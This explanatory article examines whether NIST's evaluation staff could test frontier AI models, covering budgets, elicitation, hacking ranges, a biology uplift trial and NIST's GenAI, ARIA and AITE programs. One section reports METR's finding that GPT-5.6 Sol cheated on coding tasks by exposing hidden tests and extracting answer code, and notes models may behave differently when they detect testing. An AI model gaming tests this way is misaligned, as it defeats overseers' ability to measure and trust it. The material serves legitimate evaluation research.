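In February 2025, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year, and Meyer notes that this included most of the institute's staff. ITL's long-serving testers had better protection, so an institute staffed with them would have been less exposed to the planned dismissals.

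Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), said in remarks reported by CyberScoop that NIST had lost more than 700 positions by early 2026 through resignations, deferred departures and similar measures. ITL lost about 89 staff in a year, nearly a quarter of its workforce, and had 289 left. The laboratory's figures include cybersecurity experts, mathematicians and statisticians as well as AI testers. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

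Recent budgets favour the center over the laboratories. The figures below are from Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratory programs | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
| CAISI | $11.0 million | $28.0 million |

The administration wanted to cut laboratory programs by about 14% while increasing CAISI's budget by about 155%. The extra money would pay for work on cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. A House committee proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the administration had requested.

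CAISI's $11.0 million is less than half of what NIST probably had for all its AI work in 2021, and less than the increase Anthropic proposed in 2023. The comparison is rough, because CAISI also draws on other agencies' experts and doesn't have to train or host the models. Still, NIST could have afforded a small frontier testing program before 2023 if its leaders, Congress and the sponsors had agreed to give up other work for it.

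### The 2026 bill and the change of director

Some members of Congress want to give the center a firmer legal basis. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The center could make voluntary agreements with developers and run both classified and unclassified tests. It would have no regulatory or enforcement power, and no government body could use information from a developer to regulate that developer's related activities.

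The draft would authorise $20 million a year, $8 million less than the administration requested for 2027, and the law would expire after five years. It would also let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. This suggests that the drafters saw ordinary federal hiring and pay as obstacles, as they would have been for ITL.

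Under the draft, the center would help NIST's laboratories develop standards and avoid unnecessarily duplicating the AI work that NIST already does by law. The Secretary could also study whether to move the center out of NIST. The drafters evidently thought the two bodies' work could overlap and weren't sure the center should stay at NIST permanently.

The center's leadership has also been unsettled. Chris Fall became CAISI's director in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The Commerce Department gave no public reason. It made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the center and said it expected to name a permanent head within weeks. Around the same time, the White House introduced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and managing access to some advanced models, and didn't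 list CAISI among the participating agencies.

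## What testing a frontier model requires

Even with the institute's budget and instructions, ITL's evaluation staff would have had to design the tests. A test for a dangerous capability has eight main parts: a threat model, tasks written by specialists, access to the model, elicitation, an environment where an agent can act safely, scoring, a statement of uncertainty, and a judgement of what the score means for risk. By 2023 NIST had decades of practice with some of these parts and almost none with others.

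The UK's AI Security Institute has written some of the most detailed public accounts of such tests. Its initials, AISI, are also those of the American institute's original name.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and which steps an AI model could make easier for them. It affects almost every later choice in testing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that if the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should resemble what such a person would write. Testers might take them from recorded conversations. An expert's precise questions could bring out help that a beginner would not get. To test for misuse by a well-funded group of hackers, testers should use every technique available.

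The threat model also determines how much the test has to cover. AISI found that model performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a model that scores low in one area could still give an attacker serious help in another.

Specialists then write the tasks. They often can't test the danger directly, because it would be unsafe, for example, to check a recipe for a dangerous virus by following it. Instead, they have to choose a safer task that needs similar skills and show that the two are alike, which is a problem of construct validity. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on question sets at AISI, explain that open-ended questions give a much fuller picture of a model's abilities but are hard to write and grade automatically.

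TrojAI had given NIST practice in designing a test to address a sponsor's concern, but there is no known record of ITL's evaluation staff writing hacking exercises or virology questions before 2023.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In a hacking test, the model usually works as an agent, with software passing its commands to a computer and returning the results. In April 2026, AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack runs 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

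AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run could use up to 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that testers probably now need human defenders who can detect and counter the attack. This would make a test more realistic but also more expensive. The score would also depend partly on how good the defenders were, so two laboratories could get different scores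 for the same model.

Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. NIST had dealt with a similar problem in TRANSTAC, where it tested the parts of a speech translation system separately as well as together.

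In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a tester has to know exactly which version it has, and needs access again when the developer changes the model.

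Good access also means more than permission to send the model questions. For its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the research nonprofit METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI provided a setup guide for its agent software and answered a questionnaire about risk. NIST's face recognition testers, by contrast, needed little more than a compiled library that ran on their computers.

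The tester also has to keep the attack inside the simulation. NIST kept TrojAI's detectors off any network, but a hacking agent needs a network to attack. The tester must therefore build one with flaws the agent can exploit and isolate it from everything else.

### Elicitation

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, including better prompts, tools such as a command line, and picking the best of several answers. A tester can also have copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

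In an invented example, a tester gives the same model 100 hacking exercises under three set-ups.

| Set-up | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2% | 18% |
| With a command line | 15% | 80% |
| With a command line and a larger token limit | 30% | 97% |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that every exercise is equally hard. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one success is about 80%. The model's score could be anything from 2% to 97%, depending on the tester's choices.

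Real exercises vary in difficulty. If the model solves half of them 30% of the time and can't solve the rest, it still averages 15% on one attempt, but ten attempts raise its score only to about 49%. The tester can't calculate the ten-attempt score from the one-attempt score, so they have to run the attempts.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how splitting a fixed token allowance into several runs affects the scores of six frontier models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the models averaged 41.7% when they used the whole allowance on one long run. When the researchers split it into ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run got it right, the average was 60.6%. On a set of 12 difficult mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of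 the newer models did worse with the ten shorter runs. Testers therefore have to find out how best to divide the allowance for each kind of task.

Whether to score a model on the best of ten attempts also depends on the threat. A hacker can usually tell which attempt got into the system, but a beginner with ten protocols for growing a virus may not know which one works, so a best-of-ten score would overstate the danger in that case.

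Token limits also have a large effect on test results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance on tasks that take about four hours. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million.

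A tester can check whether the limit is holding the score down. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the percentage points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if its score kept rising at the same rate. A model that scores 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million has a remaining growth of 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as levelling off. On AISI's suite of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still above that at 50 million tokens, so even those expensive runs understated what the models could do.

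More tokens don't always help. On a set of difficult medical conversations, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. The scores alone don't show whether the models had reached a real limit or the software around them suited the task badly.

A low score for a frontier model may therefore reflect weak testing. This problem doesn't arise with face matchers, because vendors tune the software themselves. Entrants did their own tuning in nearly all of NIST's tests, so its staff probably had less practice with elicitation than with any other part of frontier testing.

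A tester who tries dozens of prompts on the same exercises used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, so AISI uses separate exercises for elicitation and testing. NIST already had a similar practice in TrojAI, where it kept holdout models to catch tuning to the leaderboard.

### Three successes in ten runs

Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs suggest a success rate of 30%, but the true rate could be very different. A standard method gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%, where the ends are the rates at which the result would become surprising. If the true rate were 6.7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, the model would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

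In the hypothetical face test with 100 million impostor comparisons, the matcher missed 150 of 50,000 genuine pairs. If the genuine pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 0.25% to 0.35%. The interval for the network attack is roughly 600 times as wide in percentage points.

The improvement from 3 successes in April to 6 in May is uncertain too. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, so it was probably better, but the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence by themselves.

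Counting completed steps provides more information from each run. But ten runs of a 32-step task do not provide 320 independent results, because an agent that gets stuck on step 9 may never reach step 20. Gillick and Cox had dealt with a similar problem in continuous speech recognition.

A tester would need about 320 runs to measure a 30% success rate to within 5 percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens at around $10. At that price, with 320 runs per exercise, testing each model would cost about $3,200 for one exercise and about $227,000 for 71. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

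ITL's evaluation staff were well prepared for this part. They had used paired significance tests since the early speech evaluations and knew how many trials are needed to measure a rare error. They had less experience with samples as small as ten results, because their tests on recordings and photographs had usually produced thousands or millions, but standard statistics textbooks cover the methods for small samples.

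### A biology trial with 153 novices

A model can do well on biology questions without being much help to someone at a laboratory bench. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind on hands-on work with dual-use methods, which have both beneficial and harmful applications.

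The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. To make the assignment hard to rig, the statistician used NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, and registered in advance which times the numbers would come from.

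For eight weeks the participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goals but had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The virus they made, adeno-associated virus, isn't known to cause disease. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

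This is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. If the models had roughly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

Other results leaned slightly in the models' favour. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

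The participants may also have got less out of the models than a more skilled user would. For example, two fifths of those with models never uploaded an image. This is an elicitation problem too, although it may be realistic if the threat is a beginner working alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

Trials like this are also slow. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. AISI plans to run automated tests first, which take a few days, and to save expert probing and uplift studies for models with worrying results. Uplift studies can then show which scores on the automated tests should cause concern.

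The 2005 translation test was probably the closest ITL had come to an uplift study before 2023. NIST would have known how to randomise, blind the assessors and analyse the results, but it would have needed biologists to design the tasks and a laboratory where beginners could safely attempt them.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *50% time horizon*.

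METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

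| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

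Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can write the software, since copying an answer doesn't show that. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The choice would be harder in a hacking test, because breaking into the scoring system is itself a kind of hacking.

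NIST could disqualify a face recognition vendor for cheating, but a government that disqualified a frontier model would still not know what the model can do. The developer is not necessarily to blame, since GPT-5.6 Sol found these shortcuts during the test. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently than in ordinary use. Product testers have faced a similar problem, as when Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. People at Volkswagen arranged that deception, but a language model might pick up the behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

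METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this conduct, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, and that a sudden fall in visible misbehaviour would be more worrying. The argument is reasonable for this model but hard to apply generally, because a well-behaved model and one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour would look the same in such a test. METR says telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

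### From a score to a judgement of risk

Finally, someone has to decide what the results mean. AISI wants to set capability thresholds in advance, each with a set of tests and the scores that would count as crossing it. In April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This conclusion is careful because it specifies the target and the attacker's starting point and is limited to what AISI tested.

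METR had no reliable score, so it relied on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well be right, but the time horizon test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. NIST's face recognition testers had a stronger position because vendors had agreed to publication in advance.

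NIST had little practice in this last step because it had left buyers of face recognition software and users of its AI Risk Management Framework to decide how much error to accept. It had publicly judged how serious errors were when it set the weights in its speaker recognition tests, but those tests concerned phone calls rather than weapons.

### Did early frontier tests need more of what NIST had?

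A defender of NIST could reply that early frontier tests were weakest in the areas where NIST was strong, and there is good evidence for this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that AI developers' model reports often left out basic details of method. They proposed a checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities that covers the number of questions, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and the level of agreement among human graders. NIST had published much of this information about its own tests for decades.

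Government testers had gaps as well. In May 2026 AISI based its estimates for the longest hacking tasks on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed few people on them. Construct validity was also a problem. Language models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit for beginners who used them in a laboratory. People who had seen BLEU give translations misleading scores would probably have asked early on whether a benchmark score predicted how much a model would help in practice. By 2026 the duties of the American center's Applied Systems team included checking the validity of benchmarks, according to NIST.

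The objection is right about how the tests should have been run and reported, but good statistics can't make up for poor elicitation. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A tester who ran it 1,000 times at the lower limit and saw 50 successes would get a 95% interval of about 4% to 6.5%. One who ran it ten times at the higher limit and saw three successes would get 7% to 65%. Only the second interval includes the 30% that an attacker with enough tokens could achieve, so the first result would badly mislead anyone worried about that attacker, even though it is much more precise.

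Finding out that benchmarks overstated how much models help beginners also required a laboratory and people who could design the biology experiments. NIST's staff could have asked the right question in 2023, but they would have needed others' help to answer it.

### What NIST held before 2023

The marks below are only for ITL's evaluation staff. They leave out other NIST staff, such as ITL's cybersecurity staff, who kept a database of software flaws and might have helped write hacking tasks.

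| Part of the test | Before 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly held | Staff had turned sponsors' threats, such as trojans and blended passport photos, into tests. They had not worked out how a general-purpose model could help an attacker. |
| Tasks written by specialists | Missing | Their tasks covered speech, text, images and tampering. No hacking or virology tasks are known. |
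| Access to the model | Partly held | They had long experience of voluntary agreements with vendors, but not of testing unreleased models on a developer's servers or with safeguards removed. |
| Elicitation | Missing | Research teams and vendors tuned their own systems, and NIST scored the results. |
| Safe environment for an agent | Partly held | They could isolate untrusted code, but had not built networks for an agent to attack. |
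| Scoring | Held | They had decades of practice with answer keys, human judges and checks on automatic scores. Models that cheat were a new problem, and biology answers would need expert graders. |
| Statement of uncertainty | Held | They routinely used significance tests and knew how many trials a rare error requires. |
| Judgement of risk | Missing | They reported error rates and left sponsors, buyers and agencies to decide what was acceptable. |

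## What NIST's existing evaluation staff built for generative AI

ITL's evaluation staff launched three programs to test generative models between April 2024 and July 2026. These programs are better evidence of the staff's abilities than a list of their earlier skills. The NIST GenAI Challenge tests software that writes text against software that tries to detect machine writing. ARIA examines what happens when people use chatbots. AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) runs models on secret data, starting with models that interpret images. None of the three has published a test of a dangerous capability.

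### Writers against detectors

NIST opened the GenAI Challenge in April 2024 with a pilot on text. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks. *Generator* teams received a topic and about 25 news articles, and their software had to write a summary of at most 250 words that would pass for human work. *Discriminator* teams received summaries without the articles, and their software scored each one from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text it judged more likely to be machine-written.

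The articles came from the Document Understanding Conference, where NIST had tested automatic summaries in the 2000s. Those tests measured the quality of summaries with ROUGE and human ratings, while the new test mainly measured whether summaries looked human-written. NIST took no position on whether the summaries were true, so a false summary that fooled the detectors counted as a success.

The test included four human summaries per topic, as the old conference had, and the summaries probably date from that period. If so, NIST could be sure that nobody had used a chatbot to write them, which would be hard to guarantee with writers hired in 2024. But a detector might then have learned the habits of a few NIST assessors rather than those of human writers in general. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that some detectors may be biased towards language patterns in the human summaries.

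NIST tested the detectors in three rounds. In the first, they scored 104 summaries, 40 by people and 64 by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which NIST ran itself. NIST then added summaries from the generator teams, and by the third round the test had 1,683 summaries, only 180 of them written by people. The generator and detector teams could see their results after each round and try to improve in the next.

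### AUC and the Brier score

The main metric for detectors was *AUC*, as in TrojAI's later rounds. Here it is the share of machine–human pairs in which the detector gives the machine summary the higher score.

NIST also used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the detector's score and the correct answer (1 for machine text, 0 for human text). NIST calculated the Brier score separately for machine and human summaries. Here is an invented example with three machine summaries and two human ones.

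| | Scores for machine text | Scores for human text | AUC | Brier, machine text | Brier, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| Detector B | 0.09, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.001 |

Both detectors rank five of the six pairs correctly. For machine text, A's Brier score is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.18. B gives each text a tenth of A's score, so the ranking is the same, but a teacher using B who treated scores above 0.5 as machine writing would never catch anyone. The two Brier scores average about 0.13 for A and 0.44 for B, compared with 0.25 for a detector that always answers 0.5.

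This pair of scores addresses a weakness of TrojAI's later rounds, where the main score didn't measure whether a detector's probabilities were reliable. Generators aimed for the opposite results from detectors. An AUC of 0.5 meant that a detector couldn't tell the generator's summaries from human ones, and a lower AUC meant that it tended to rate the human summaries as more likely to be machine-written.

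### Results of the pilot

Of the 172 organisations and other entrants that registered, only 14 organisations took part. Six teams made 48 valid generator submissions. Eleven teams made 347 of the 348 detector submissions, and NIST made the other one.

The best detectors did very well from the first round, when one entry had an AUC of 1.000 on GPT-4's summaries and 0.996 on GPT-3.5's. Another entry from the same team gave almost every summary a score near zero. On GPT-3.5's summaries, it had an AUC of 0.48 and a Brier score for machine text of 1.00, the worst possible.

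A generator's success depended heavily on which detector it faced. In the third round, one generator entry had an AUC of 0.22 against one team's detector and 0.997 against another's. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that the generated text seemed more human than text written by people. A claim that text is "indistinguishable from human text" is therefore unreliable unless the detector is specified. The second detector was also the stronger one, meeting a strict standard for both AUC and Brier scores against 26 generator entries, including GPT-4.

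Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved, since a larger share of their AUC scores was close to 1 in each round. The evidence for this is weak because the test sets changed between rounds, five of the 11 teams had dropped out by the third, and one team made 92 of the 161 final submissions. Rerunning the first-round detectors on the third test set, as NIST had done with mothballed speaker recognition systems, would have been a much better check. Teams also saw their scores after each submission, so they had more chances to tune their software than face recognition vendors, who wait four months.

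The pilot's published results identify teams only by codes such as "804fe", so they don't show whether a frontier developer entered. OpenAI's models appeared because NIST used them as baselines. The older model could process the articles for only 27 of the 45 topics because of its context limit.

The project's human subjects review has a 2023 number, so ITL staff were probably preparing the test before 2024. The last submissions arrived on 27 January 2025, and NIST published the report that June, 14 months after the launch. Some of that time went on paperwork. Generator teams had to sign one agreement to use NIST's data and another to give NIST their summaries. NIST staff needed legal and security approval for outside software they used to create test data, unless it was already approved. A frontier testing team in ITL would probably have faced similar requirements.

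Yooyoung Lee and Hari Iyer presented the results at the program's first text workshop in March 2025. In the report, the team thanks Mark Przybocki for his guidance. The work drew on the summary tests for its material and on NIST's media forensics tests for the idea of detecting fakes. Machine text that passes as human could help fraudsters or propagandists, and Iyer and colleagues mention the security risk. But the pilot measured whether software mistook the text for human writing and did not test whether the text could deceive people into doing anything.

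In October 2026 NIST listed new challenges on text and on image watermarks as under way, with challenges on images and audio to follow. The program now includes *prompters*, who compete to write better instructions for a language model. This makes elicitation part of an ITL test, although outside teams do the eliciting and NIST does the scoring.

### ARIA and its stand-ins for danger

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI in May 2024 under Reva Schwartz, and it was a larger departure from the older tests. NIST's *evaluation plan* criticizes existing approaches for paying too little attention to how people interact with AI and act on what it tells them. Of the older tests, the program most resembles TREC, where trained people also judged what systems produced. The program's staff included veterans of the older work, such as Jonathan Fiscus, who had spent years on scoring speech recognisers.

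Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Fiscus and colleagues. Each application was a chatbot built for one or more of three scenarios. Each scenario represented a more serious risk, identified in the instructions to testers in the pilot report (NIST, 2025).

| Scenario | What the chatbot should do | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
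| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits a person's diet | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help someone plan a trip | False statements made with confidence |

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In *model testing*, it sent them a fixed list of prompts. The meal planner's list had eight, including requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian and for someone with coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for example by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, people used the chatbots as they might at home, then filled in a questionnaire.

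A chatbot broke its rules if it revealed information it should have withheld or withheld information it was allowed to share. Counting both makes sense because a chatbot that refused every question would otherwise look perfectly safe.

Seven annotators marked 508 conversations. They recorded 185 judgements that a chatbot had broken its rules, 445 that it hadn't and 111 that they couldn't tell.

### Following one branch of a CoRIx tree

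ARIA combined these judgements in the *Contextual Robustness Index* (CoRIx), which uses a *measurement tree*, a diagram in which each score summarises the scores below it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents trees for three of the applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions.

Every answer first becomes a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. Based on the published scores, a field tester's rating of 6 out of 7 for a chatbot's helpfulness appears to become (7 − 6) / 6 × 10, or about 1.67. The tree then combines the numbers for each question, then for each kind of judge, and then for each type of test.

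The meal planner's model testing branch had five scores from annotators:

| Problem | Score |
|---|---|
| Did not work as claimed | 9.00 |
| Did not address the request | 7.00 |
| Broke its rules | 5.33 |
| Gave out-of-date information | 4.24 |
| Would leave a user dissatisfied | 5.95 |

The mean is 31.52 / 5, or 6.30. Model testing used no questionnaires, so its score is also 6.30. Red teaming scored 3.39, the mean of 3.74 from annotators and 3.05 from the red teamers. Field testing scored 2.80.

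The tree's overall score is the highest of the three, so the meal planner's was 6.30. A mean would have been about 4.2. Taking the maximum is cautious because it keeps an average from hiding a serious problem in one type of test. But here it meant that a short list of scripted prompts determined the whole result, while the people who used the chatbot had few complaints. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples. They suggest three explanations, which can't be distinguished from the score alone: users may have missed real faults, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

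Scores from the branches can also differ because the branches measure different things. Field testers gave the TV chatbot a score of zero for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for broken rules in the same type of test. Some testers may not have recognised a spoiler for a show they hadn't seen. The annotators also counted cases in which the chatbot withheld harmless information, which the testers' question didn't cover.

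The scores for low-value information look odd. All three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. The applications used different models for different jobs, so the near-identical scores probably reflect the annotators or the calculation method more than the chatbots. Only two annotators worked on that category of question in the whole pilot, and they made 65 annotations. Greenberg and colleagues nevertheless list superfluous content among the recurring risks.

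NIST's evaluation staff are open about most of the method's limits. The trees have no measure of uncertainty, so the staff warn readers not to rank the applications. Different choices about a tree's structure could change its scores, and CoRIx still needs formal validation. The missing uncertainty measure is surprising, because NIST had attached significance tests to speech recognition scores in the 1990s. Combining questionnaires with expert labels makes uncertainty harder to calculate, but even a rough interval would have shown how little evidence supported the meal planner's score of 6.30.

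The pilot report came out in November 2025, 18 months after the launch. Greenberg and colleagues say that one of their three applications used a proprietary model and the other two used open-source models, but they don't name them, so readers can't tell from the results whether any frontier developer took part. NIST has since prepared the method for others to use. *Search Publications by*, NIST's index of staff papers, lists a September 2026 manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated a month after the TEVV-Athlon draft. Przybocki co-wrote the manual.

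### An exercise NIST didn't publish

In October 2024 NIST also held a red-teaming exercise under ARIA with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. WIRED's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) reports that a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI products and found 139 ways to make them misbehave. The targets included Meta's Llama, so this exercise did involve a major developer's model.

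Participants in the exercise used the risk categories in NIST's Generative AI Profile and found some of them too loosely defined to apply. NIST never published its report on the exercise. Anonymous sources told WIRED that NIST held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

### AITE returns to secret data

AITE is much closer to NIST's traditional work. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, the successor to the Information Access Division, launched it on 24 July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data can bring NIST a test, and developers can submit models for NIST to run on it. NIST (2026) expects the program to eventually cover hundreds of tasks, subject areas and data sets, and plans to publish results under each model's name. NIST's face recognition tests also used unpublished data and named results.

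AITE began with three tests of vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. One concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. In another, the model checks variants, places where a person's genome differs from a reference. The figures below come from NIST's *AITE Overview* and *AITE Test Results* and cover a single open-source model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1".

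| Test | What the model must decide | Trials | Score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Whether a measurement shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Squared error, 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Genomics | Whether all the variants listed for a stretch of genome are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate, 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost, 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 |

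The genomics result is worse than guessing. The score averages the false alarm rate and the miss rate, so tossing a coin or always answering "yes" would give 0.5. The interval excludes 0.5, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Reversing all the model's answers would have reduced the score to 0.44.

The model may have learned a misleading pattern, or the prompt may not have made the question clear. The second would be a small-scale case of the elicitation problem, and a better prompt could raise the model's accuracy considerably.

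The public safety test uses a detection cost function, the kind of score NIST applied to speaker recognition in the 1990s. All three results have intervals, unlike those from ARIA. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against expecting a score on these few tasks to carry over to new ones.

As of mid-August 2026, only the example model had results, and no later results are known. AITE was then in the first of four planned phases, in which NIST planned to accept very few outside models and tests. No frontier developer is known to have taken part. The overview of the tests doesn't mention hacking or weapons, and the genomics test is about checking data for medicine and research.

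### Assignment or ability?

Dangerous capabilities were already the institute's responsibility when these three programs began, so their absence from the programs is little evidence of what ITL's staff could have done. Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* reported in 2024 that ARIA would support the institute's work. Schwartz told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, that ARIA was a research program and wasn't designed for oversight or certification.

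ARIA used harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, such as TV spoilers, so NIST could practise red teaming without handling dangerous material or hiring people who understood it. Anyone who has watched *Friends*, the series used in ARIA's model testing prompts, can recognise a spoiler, but grading biology answers takes experts. A spoiler test also measures whether a chatbot withholds what it knows, whereas a capability test has to establish what it knows. NIST could have kept much of ARIA's procedure for a biology test, but it would have had to replace the questions and most of the judges.

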